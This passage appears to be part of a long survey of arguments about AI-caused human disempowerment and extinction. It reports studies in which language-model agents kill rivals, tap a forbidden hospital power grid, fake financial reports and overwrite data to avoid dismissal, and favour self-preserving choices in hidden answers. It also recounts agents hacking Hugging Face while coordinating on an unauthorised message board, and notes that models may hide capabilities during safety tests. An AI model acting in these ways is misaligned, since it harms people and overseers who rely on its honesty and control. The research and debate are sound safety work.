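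Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, applies the term to AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs, because this reduces human control. Hendrycks also compares an AI told not to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has all the first one's options and more, so he expects it to generally do better.

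How quickly selection works depends on how much of their resources the AIs use to look after humans. Suppose that 99% of AIs use 1% of their resources for this, the rest use nothing, and each AI leaves successors in proportion to the resources it has left. After about 900 generations, 99% of AIs will use nothing to look after humans. Hendrycks points out that AI generations could be very short. At one generation a day, this change would take two and a half years. If looking after humans took only a millionth of an AI's resources, the same change would take about nine million generations, and almost any other difference between the AIs would matter more. The argument is therefore much stronger if looking after humans takes a large share of an AI's resources.

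### Testing the three conditions

AIs that people select and copy show variation, inheritance and differences in fitness to some degree, but the details weaken Hendrycks's conclusion.

He expects plenty of variation because companies, armies and private users will adapt AIs to their own needs. Boudry and Friederich ask where the new variation would come from. In living things, much of it comes from random errors in copying DNA. Computers make very few copying errors, so most differences between AIs may be deliberate changes by engineers. And if a million copies of one model have the same goals, selection among them can't change how much they care about humans.

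Inheritance is easy to establish in a weak sense. Companies reuse methods and training data even when they train a new model from scratch, so new models resemble old ones. Hendrycks argues that this is enough, because the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait changes over time, doesn't require exact copying. The equation can be written as:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here *z* could be the amount an AI spends on humans and *w* the number of successors it leaves, with bars marking averages. Δz̄ is the change in average spending from one generation to the next. The covariance Cov(w, z) is negative if AIs that spend less leave more successors, the effect Hendrycks worries about. The last term is the average of *w* times Δz, the change in spending from an AI to its successor. If developers train each new model to be more considerate than the last, this term is positive and can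 outweigh the covariance. The three conditions don't determine which effect is larger.

The last condition depends on who decides which AIs spread. While people decide, AIs generally have to serve people to be copied. Heylighen calls this the opposite of selfishness and thinks it makes AIs submissive and sycophantic, so that they flatter their users instead of trying to control them. Hendrycks answers that an AI can spread by merely appearing useful, and that one entangled in a company's daily operations is likely to outlast one that is easy to switch off. Both of his claims are plausible, since companies often keep bad software because replacing it is a nuisance. But they give us reason to expect AIs that are deceptive or hard to remove, which doesn't show that AIs would let their customers die. AIs that spend nothing on humans gain a clear advantage only when humans no longer pay for AIs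 or choose which ones to copy.

If several AIs had escaped human control, they would already be competing with one another. Hendrycks argues that the usual evolutionary sources of cooperation wouldn't help humans in that case. Reciprocity lasts only while both sides have something to offer, which is why people rarely cooperate with ravens. Kin selection favours relatives, but humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs. Group selection favours effective groups, and a group of AIs would probably do better without humans.

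This seems right for blind selection, but AIs might choose their successors' traits. Boudry and Friederich note that self-improving AIs could eventually direct AI development as human engineers do now. An AI with a slight concern for humans could deliberately pass it on. Competition could still eliminate its successors if rivals gained enough of an advantage by lacking that concern.

### The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

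Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry revived the evolutionary argument in a 2026 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. In the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the environment. They think current trends may soon produce AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution. Müller said in a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that such systems would be particularly hard to control.

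Maarten Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and later in a PNAS commentary, which he describes in *What Does AI Want?* He takes the evolutionary argument more seriously than instrumental convergence, which he thinks rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. But he disputes how close AI is to evolving by natural selection.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer with the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures when damage could be serious or irreversible. This is a good argument for taking precautions, but it isn't evidence that humans are losing control of which AIs spread. Any such loss might also be hard to spot. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators need a measurable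 way to tell when an AI system has become evolvable enough to require controls, and should examine the whole system around a model as well as the model.

### Gradual disempowerment

Competition could also take power away from humans even if every AI did what its owner asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey orders. People can influence institutions by voting or choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think being needed may matter more. This source of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed human work.

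They describe a process that could go roughly like this:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most jobs, and companies that keep human workers lose business to companies that don't.
2. People earn a smaller share of total income, so what they want has less effect on what the economy produces.
3. Governments get most of their revenue from taxes on AI profits and have less reason to look after their citizens. Something similar happens in "rentier states", which live on oil money and depend little on taxing their people.
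4. AI takes over much of the work of the police and the army, so a government no longer depends on people who might refuse its orders, and it can stop protests early.
5. Companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes the earlier changes harder to reverse.

This process doesn't require an AI to attack anyone or to want power. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the argument to culture. Until now, an ideology that destroyed the people who held it has tended to disappear with them. If AIs could create and spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could survive without human followers, however much harm it did to people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough and partly critical notes on the paper, calls the point about culture great.

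A milder loss of independence could begin in ordinary conversations with chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real AI use for signs of "situational disempowerment", in which relying on an AI distorts people's view of reality or leads them to judge or act against their own values. It treats this as less permanent and less structural than the process Kulveit and colleagues describe. It also predicts that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AIs working alone. Someone can take bad advice from a chatbot without losing a job or a vote, so we can't use these conversations to measure how far the larger process has gone, but they could make people less likely to notice it.

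### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues underestimate resistance. He says they include only feedback loops that make the problem worse and leave out those that would slow it down. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without much opposition, whereas he expects organised resistance and perhaps major conflict. He also points out that people react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that makes it fail, and fear of advanced AI could similarly cause an upheaval before the AI arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

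The possibility that people would resist politically is a good objection to treating disempowerment as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might fail to stop it, but they don't examine in detail how a political struggle over AI might go. Such a struggle wouldn't necessarily help humans keep control, however. Governments that feared unrest or war might automate their armies sooner, and resistance would be much harder once strikes no longer stopped production.

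Some people expect the law to protect humans. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a proposed corporate form for AI agents called the "A-corp", responds to the objection that A-corps would speed up human disempowerment by arguing that governments can redistribute income, especially to people who lose their jobs, and that humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* argues that this kind of answer passes the problem from one institution to another. Governments can regulate the economy, and culture can influence governments, but all three would be coming to depend less on people at the same time.

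That reply shows that having several institutions protects humans less than it might seem to, but not that the vote would stop working. An election matters only if officials, judges and soldiers carry out the result. If AIs did those jobs and reliably obeyed the law, voters could keep real power even though nobody needed their labour.

Faithful AI advisers might also help, because people could ask them where a policy would lead and reject it if the answer was permanent disempowerment. But Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AIs isn't enough, because each can follow its instructions while society drifts away from what people want. Like the careful AI in the growth race, a company might know where automation was heading and still be unable to stop unless others did too. Good advice would make it easier to negotiate an agreement, but misaligned AIs would have no particular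 reason to give good advice.

### From lost influence to extinction

People could lose all their influence and still live comfortably. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls this disempowerment permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. Relying on AI doesn't by itself meet that definition, since people often delegate decisions but can still change the rules later.

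Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but control less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't meet their basic needs. They describe only briefly how this could end in extinction. AI systems might outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials until necessities became unaffordable. The economy might also stop maintaining supply chains that only humans needed.

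Competition for electricity shows on a small scale how this could work. Data centres need power, land and capital that people could use for other things. Suppose a family will pay up to 30 cents for a unit of electricity during a shortage, while a data centre can make 50 cents by using it. In an open market, the electricity will go to the data centre, even though nobody there wishes the family any harm. This isn't evidence of extinction risk, because humans own the data centres and use their services, companies can build more power stations, and governments can reserve electricity for homes. The danger Kulveit and colleagues describe would arise only if people lost these protections.

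In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks humans would be unlikely to survive gradual disempowerment for long, even if AIs served their users and developers faithfully.

For competition between AIs to crowd humans out, the human share of resources would have to become extremely small. Growing everyone's food might take a little less than a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, so humans could feed everyone if they controlled 1% of that sunlight, but not if they controlled 0.01%. The arguments about wages and votes are reasons to expect the human share to fall, but they don't show that it would fall this far.

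It's also possible that nobody else would be willing to make up the difference. After ten doublings of the economy, maintaining everyone's present standard of living would take only about a thousandth of total output, provided that land and energy didn't become more expensive relative to everything else. Fierce competition might make AI-run companies and states unwilling to spare even that much. But competition would have to be much stronger to have this effect than to deprive people of their influence, and the competitors could agree to prevent it.

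## What experiments with AI agents show about scarcity and harm

Researchers cannot experiment on a superintelligence, but they have put existing language models into situations where energy is short or somebody is about to switch them off, and counted how often the models harm others. In most of these experiments, the model acts as an agent. A program describes the model's situation in words, the model replies with an action, and the program works out the result and describes the new situation.

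### Fighting over energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) uses a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents that compete for resources. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy and standing still uses 1, while reaching a food source adds 50. An agent can share energy with a neighbour, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. It dies when its energy runs out. The agents receive no instruction to survive, but their instructions list killing as an option and describe what it yields.

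Masumori and Ikegami tested eight models. When there was food and up to 60 agents could live on the grid, GPT-4o shared a lot and attacked occasionally, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also made some attacks. The paper gives no overall attack rate for these runs, so they can't be compared exactly with the scarcity runs. To test extreme scarcity, they put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. They then repeated the test with one added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

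| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy (without the game sentence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages and their spread are consistent with only six trials for each model and prompt, which is very few. A model that attacked 30% of the time would have a 12% chance of not attacking in six trials. GPT-4o's drop from five attacks to one could also be due to chance. If the extra sentence made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

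Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" because its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. But a strong instinct shouldn't disappear so easily, and the result fits just as well with a model that responds to cues in the prompt.

Another of their tests is also evidence against a general survival instinct. They told agents to fetch a treasure that lay beyond a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o obeyed in every trial when the path was safe but in only a third when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro had killed a neighbour to live a little longer in half its trials in a different test.

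Greater scarcity doesn't always bring more attacks. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a small world and varied how much food each one used per turn. At the lowest level of food use, the agents attacked each other 76 times in one 60-turn game and 85 times in another. At the highest, they attacked 19 times in a game that lasted only 20 turns because they died so quickly. Attacks made up roughly one in eight actions at the lowest level and one in ten at the highest, so early deaths explain most of the drop in attacks, but there is no sign that scarcity made attacks more frequent. Trade was most common at intermediate levels, with 29 trades compared with 8 to 12 at the extremes.

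Pasichnyk ran most settings only once, so small differences mean little. But an older Claude model attacked dozens of times in these runs, even when food needs were low, while the two newer Claude models in the two-agent test never did. Both the models and the rules differed between the tests, and it's hard to say which mattered more.

Agents can also do damage without attacking anyone. In *The Energy Society* (2026), every word an agent generates draws on the budget that keeps it running, and agents advise each other on what to do each day. When they had to compete, some gave self-serving advice. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes GovSim, an earlier experiment in which groups of agents shared a renewable resource and most groups failed to preserve it. It also cites evidence that better reasoning doesn't reliably make agents cooperate. So even if there is enough of a resource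 for everyone, it can still run out if nobody limits their use.

### Harming humans with energy to spare

The victims in the experiments described so far were all other AI agents. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave agents a way to survive by harming humans. Four copies of the same model have to last 13 turns, and each copy needs 12.5 units of energy to do so. They can draw on a shared battery or tap a power grid for 10 units at a time. The agents are told that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that tapping it is forbidden and harms people.

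When energy is plentiful, each agent starts with 30 units and needs no more. When it is scarce, each starts with 10 units and the battery holds another 10, so all four can survive if each takes 2.5 from the battery. The table shows how many times the four agents tapped the grid in total, averaged over ten runs, for six of the eleven models.

| Model | Start with 30 units | Start with 15 units | Start with 10 units |
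|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Scarcity made the three worst models behave worse, but the choice of model made a much bigger difference than the amount of energy. The results under plenty matter most for the non-competition argument. The o4-mini agents started with 120 units between them and needed 50, yet they took an average of 266 more from the grid. They already had enough energy to leave the hospitals alone, so having enough for both sides did not protect the humans, at least from these models.

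The agents may have been keeping a safety margin, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps checking its 32 paperclips, or they may have been bad at arithmetic. In one run, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent with 16 units of power and at most nine turns left described its power as "dangerously low" and tapped the grid. A more capable model would be less likely to make that mistake, so better reasoning might prevent some of this harm.

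The instructions also encouraged this behavior. They made survival the agent's primary goal, urged it to act instead of talking too long, and gave it no other work. Mohammadi and Yavari added a short passage saying that the agent feels guilty after tapping the grid and satisfied after giving or receiving energy. Under scarcity, this cut taps from 36.0 to 8.5 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 31.3 to 20.8 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

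Claude 3.5 Haiku agents hardly ever tapped the grid, and only 45% of them survived when energy was scarce. Poor planning was partly to blame, since they could all have lived by dividing the battery evenly. But they left the grid alone even while they were dying, although their instructions put survival first. If their behaviour in the simulation indicates how they would act elsewhere, training can produce a much stronger regard for humans than the slight concern that would be enough to save people from a patient AI with access to space.

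### Shutdown and assigned goals

In other experiments, humans plan to replace the AI or switch it off, which bears on the premise that they are no threat to it. The best known is Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", in which models blackmailed an executive. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) mentions two motives that such tests give a model: avoiding replacement and protecting a goal set in its instructions, such as serving American interests. The two are hard to separate, since a model that is replaced can no longer pursue its goal.

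Jaipersaud and Creager treat both as one kind of decision, in which the model must either do something harmful or lose its goal. They studied it in a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They first had the model compare goals in pairs, saying which would be worse to lose, and used the answers to score each goal's importance. They scored the severity of harms in the same way. Then they paired goals with harms, asked the model to choose, and measured the probability *p* that it would choose the harm. Their results roughly follow this pattern:

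p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

d ≈ a + b × importance − c × severity

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the model's answers. If *d* is −2, the probability of harm is 12%. If a more important goal raises *d* by 1, the probability rises to 27%. Importance and severity together explained more than half of the variation among conflicts not used to fit the formula.

An agent indifferent to the harm would have a *c* of zero. This model weighed the harm against its goal, but a sufficiently important goal could still outweigh the harm. That is closer to Thorstad's agent with several values than to Russell's coffee robot. The danger therefore depends on how much importance the AI gives its task.

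How often the model chose harm depended on how the scenario was presented. Adding a fictional setting made the model more likely to refuse. Harm was more common when the model acted through software tools instead of answering in free text. It was rarer when the model had to discover the conflict by reading through a mailbox, but mostly because the model often never reached a decision. If only 10% of runs reached a decision and the model chose harm in 60% of those, the overall rate would be 6%, which would make the model look much safer than it is.

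Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, put four models in charge of a company's accounts and warned them that they would be dismissed after consecutive losses. Each model went through five years of accounts five times. All reports for the two profitable years were accurate. For the three years with losses, the models faked 31 of 60 reports, and in 23 of those cases they also overwrote the raw data. This shows that the models would deceive their employers, but not that they did it to survive. They might have faked profits to please the company, which would also explain why they reported the profitable years accurately.

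The researchers also wrote 1,000 short scenarios, each with a safe choice that might get the AI shut down and a risky choice that would preserve it. They tested 20 models and asked each for two answers, a "superficial thought" to show to users and an "inner thought" to keep hidden. GPT-5-Chat made the risky choice in 0.9% of its public answers and 92.7% of its hidden ones. For Claude Opus 4.1, the figures were 1.5% and 2.9%, though it refused to answer about a third of the time.

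Asking a model for both a hidden thought and a public one comes close to asking it to play a two-faced character. Qwen3-8B made the risky choice in about 26% of its hidden answers but only 8% of the time when it gave a single answer. Lu and colleagues accept that they can't establish what a model really thinks.

A smaller test gives more evidence about motive. Lu and colleagues added a reminder that completing the mission mattered most and that a model can't help anyone once it is shut down. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 8% to 46% with this reminder, but only to 15% when the model was told how much its work benefited society. The first reminder also had the larger effect on the two other models they tested. This fits the idea that an AI might resist shutdown for the sake of its task. But the first reminder also called a model that has been shut down "useless", so it appealed to more than the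 task.

### Resource-seeking during ordinary work

None of these scenarios closely resembles ordinary work. Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested models as administrators of a realistic computer system and looked for power-seeking that the job didn't require, including gathering extra resources and avoiding oversight. After correcting for measurement errors, they estimated a rate between 0 and about 5% for each model. Their method caught every case when they told models to seek power, so it probably didn't miss obvious cases. The models were more prone to other faults, such as following a task's literal wording while missing its purpose, and resisting changes to their goals.

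Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) found something similar in *Instrumental Choices*. They ran ten models through 1,680 trials to test whether the models would break instructions when doing so was useful for their goals. They varied the stakes, the clarity of the instructions, whether anyone was monitoring, and whether the model could finish the task honestly. Most models broke the instructions occasionally. Two Gemini models accounted for 66% of the violations, and three tasks accounted for 85%.

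If every capable agent sought resources by default, the cases should be more evenly spread. Their concentration suggests that training and the details of the task matter a lot, as critics of instrumental convergence would expect. But the theory is about agents that can plan far ahead and gain a great deal from extra resources, and an administrator with a small job to finish may have no use for more computers. Low rates in such a setting are reassuring about the models people use for routine work, but they are weak evidence about how an AI with an ambitious goal and the means to pursue it would behave.

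Researchers also measure power-seeking indirectly, by testing for other behaviours. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, lists some of these. In one experiment, models playing chess against a powerful program sometimes altered the board in their favour, especially when told that they couldn't win by normal play. In another, models working on maths problems sometimes overwrote a command to shut down. Cheating at chess shows that a model may break rules to reach a goal, but it is very different from trying to acquire resources at human expense.

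### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents harmed a real company while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. A large group of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers, including Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, spend six days at its offices studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by the technology company noze, reports that 700 of about 1,200 agents took part.

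According to noze's summary, METR concluded that the agents were trying to understand how the software that scored their test worked. They harmed Hugging Face while trying to do this, though they weren't competing with it for energy or land and it wasn't threatening to shut them down. This is a counterexample to the idea that an AI will leave others alone if it has no quarrel with them and doesn't need what they need. It bears most on the last of the five premises, because an assigned task can supply a motive unrelated to hostility or rivalry.

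The incident is weaker evidence about how far an AI would go. The test was about hacking, which encouraged the agents to look for ways into computer systems, and breaking into a company's computers is very different from killing people. The evidence about motive is also imperfect. noze notes that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so what an agent appears to have written doesn't always show why it acted.

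### Role-play, test awareness and dependence on humans

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people fighting to stay alive and includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. Masumori and Ikegami trace their agents' behaviour to survival reasoning in the training text. A model in a world without food may be continuing a familiar story. An agent that imitates a villain while controlling real equipment can still do as much damage as one that intends harm. But imitation should vary more with how the situation is described than behaviour driven by a stable goal. Single sentences had large effects in these experiments, which looks more like imitation.

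A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It could then behave better than usual, which would make the low rates of power-seeking underestimates, or it could conclude that the victims are imaginary and stop caring about them, which would make the high rates of harm overestimates. The experiments on framing don't show which error is larger. Telling agents that they were in a game made two of the three aggressive models less violent and left the third unchanged, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct refused more often in a fictional setting. The attack on Hugging Face avoids part of this problem because the victim was real, although the agents may not have believed that it was.

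The simulations with the highest rates of harm are also limited by the age of their models, which date from 2024 and 2025. The results vary too much between models to show a trend we could extend to a superintelligence. Masumori and Ikegami write that larger models are more aggressive, but in their two-agent trials, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

No experiment involves an AI that could do without humans. No agent therefore had to compare the effort of removing humanity with the effort of working around it, so the premise about how much effort coexistence takes remains largely untested. Mohammadi and Yavari's world also leaves out AI's dependence on human workers. When agents tap the grid, hospitals and homes lose power, but this has no consequences for the agents because nobody in those buildings is needed to keep the grid running.

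## How loss-of-control assessments treat extinction

No experiment can show what a superintelligence would do with humans once it no longer needed them, so governments and researchers rely on expert assessments. Most of these cover loss of control, which is broader than extinction. Some address whether an AI would want to kill everyone, some whether it could, and others only whether people could stop it.

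### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a series of scientific reports on AI risk. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It counts a situation as loss of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This definition does not specify the AI's goals or require that anyone die.

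The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), named two requirements for the scenarios people usually discuss. An AI would need abilities far beyond those of existing systems, and it would have to use them to undermine human control, either because someone designed it to or because of a technical fault. Neither these requirements nor the 2026 definition mentions competition for resources. An AI could meet both requirements whether or not it competed with humans for resources such as electricity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses competition for jobs, and notes that some economists expect wages and employment to fall substantially if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks. That competition is over income, and it could happen while humans were still in control.

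According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 edition lists loss of control among the risks from malfunctions, alongside faults such as invented facts and bad code. Treating it as a malfunction fits an indifferent AI better than a hostile one. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the report's judgement that existing systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. According to the security association ASIS International, some experts call loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to worry about. The 2025 edition reported that some experts take seriously outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

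The judgement about existing systems came five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, July 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is more urgent in tone. It says that AI abilities and behaviours that undermine control have become a major challenge for safety testing and are early warnings of loss of control. A model that can tell it is being tested may hide what it can do or pretend to share its developers' goals. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so people may struggle to check whether the oversight works.

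These two assessments are compatible, because a model could spoil a safety test without being able to escape permanently. The Singapore document is a research agenda. The research it calls for on loss of control would help people notice a dangerous AI in time, but they would learn much less from it about whether an AI that had already escaped would let them live.

### Grading a loss of control

People use the term "loss of control" for events of very different sizes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition in AI research and no adequate basis for one in other safety-critical industries. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Signals in the Noise* (2026)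 notes that even a chatbot getting round one of its restrictions is technically a loss of control. It also describes the Institute for Security and Technology's scheme for grading warnings from 0 to 5. The institute counts an event as loss of control only if the operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme on the international report's definition, under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. People can still work towards regaining control in the first case, but in the second the loss is permanent. A permanent loss of control would not always lead to extinction or even catastrophe, and could instead leave people living in a dystopia or with no influence at all. The first report in the international series, *International Scientific Report on the Safety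 of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), also said that an irreversible loss of control is not necessarily catastrophic.

A scale based on how hard it is to regain control can rank disasters very differently from a count of deaths, so a high rating on it is not a prediction of extinction. An AI that ruled the world forever and kept everyone comfortable would be in the worst category, while a failed takeover that killed a billion people would be in a milder one if humans got control back. This ranking makes sense for people who manage incidents, since they need to know whether they can still do anything.

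### RAND's study of whether AI could kill everyone

In 2025 RAND published a study of extinction itself. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They tested it against three dangers:

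- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team thinks some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- **Disease.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team considers extinction by engineered disease plausible, but the AI would also have to kill communities that had isolated themselves.
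- **Climate change.** Carbon dioxide alone would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable if an AI arranged to produce them on a large scale without anyone stopping it.

Vermeer concludes that causing extinction would be immensely challenging for an AI but not impossible. His team thinks that an AI would fail unless it met four conditions:

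1. It has the objective of causing extinction.
2. It controls the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It can persuade humans to help and hide what it is doing for long enough.
4. It can keep going without humans, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society collapsed.

Vermeer says the team asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. The first condition, that the AI has extinction as an objective, therefore assumes what the non-competition argument denies. He also writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. That may be true of the three he examined, but an AI whose industry kept doubling on Earth would eventually make the planet too hot for people, even without that objective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls "Will AI Hate Humanity?" the wrong question and has a separate section on why an AI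 need not be malevolent.

An AI that can already do as it wishes would meet the other conditions much more easily. It would control the physical systems and have nobody to hide from. It would still need machines to run its power stations and factories, but it could wait until it had them. So most of the difficulty the team found applies to an AI that is still trying to gain control.

Critics who study existential risk replied with a similar argument, that conquerors seldom need to kill a whole population. In 1940, for example, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had taken control in this way could take as long as it liked to exterminate humanity, by any method. The critics also objected that a superintelligence would not be limited to three dangers that humans already know about.

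Isolated survivors are the main obstacle to extinction in RAND's disease scenario, and an AI with centuries to spare could search for them. But having plenty of time is not a reason to kill anyone. The Nazi occupiers of the Netherlands had the power to kill because they controlled the country, but their aims determined whom they killed. They murdered most of the country's Jews, while most Dutch people survived the occupation.

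### Survival stories

Philosophers have tried to break the risk into stages. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways that humans might survive:

- AI research reaches a technical plateau, so AI never becomes extremely powerful.
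- People ban further development.
- Powerful AI arrives, but its developers succeed in aligning it with human values.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that goes wrong.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four of these stories fail, so we can find the chance of destruction by multiplying their chances of failure. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each story has a 50% chance of coming true, given that the ones before it have failed. The chance that all four fail is then 1 in 16, or about 6%. If each has only a 20% chance, that figure rises to about 41% (0.8⁴). Svarc notes in *Defending Alignment* that the timeframe is the next few thousand years, which is demanding because a ban or a system of oversight would have to last that long.

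The non-competition argument concerns an AI that exists, is misaligned and can do as it wishes, so all four survival stories have already failed. The scheme then leaves destruction as the only outcome. It includes no separate story in which a misaligned AI spares people because it cares about them slightly, expects a reward from aliens or finds them useful.

The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list may be missing some survival stories, which would make the method an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that the overestimate is very large. They compare the method to working out whether a friend will miss a party by listing illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. They argue that if you have thought about it properly, a reason missing from the list is unlikely. But people can draw on experience to list why friends miss parties,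 which they can't do for what a superintelligence would do after taking over.

Svarc objects that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction. Countries often have conflicting goals without wiping each other out, and a country can want power while caring at least a little about people elsewhere. Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter each other because their strength is comparable, whereas humans could not deter a superintelligence. They also argue that an AI would have more reason for drastic action if people kept deleting its predecessors and taking the products of its labour. The reply about deterrence is convincing for a superintelligence, but it does not answer Svarc's point about caring, since a strong country that cares a little about a weak one may leave it alone even when it has nothing to fear.

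Cappelen and colleagues discuss resource competition in their reply to another critic, Kate Vredenburgh. Drawing on work by the philosopher Adam Bales and others, she suggests that competition between humans and AI might leave people alive but very badly off. Cappelen and colleagues ask why an AI that had reason to push humans down to subsistence would stop there, when pushing them lower would free more resources. This is a good question about an AI that is indifferent to people and has no use for them, but an AI might stop at subsistence if it profited from human labor, as in Thompson's models, or if it cared just enough to keep people alive.

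Cappelen and colleagues also consider, but leave open, whether humans would be safer with many superintelligent AIs than with one. Suppose any AI has a 30% chance of being aligned. With a single AI, humans have a 30% chance of surviving. With many AIs that bargain peacefully, about 30% of the resources would belong to aligned ones, which could keep humans alive. But the AIs might fight instead, the misaligned ones might be able to kill everyone easily, or the aligned ones might be weaker because alignment had limited their abilities.

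### Harm as a by-product of an AI race

Resource competition is more central to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would create three dangers: a rival might win, the race might cause a war, or humans might lose control of AI. Their main concern about AI is that, even without being hostile, it could harm people as a by-product of its goals, for example by consuming resources people need. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humans to ants whose anthill is in a valley that engineers want to flood for a hydroelectric dam.

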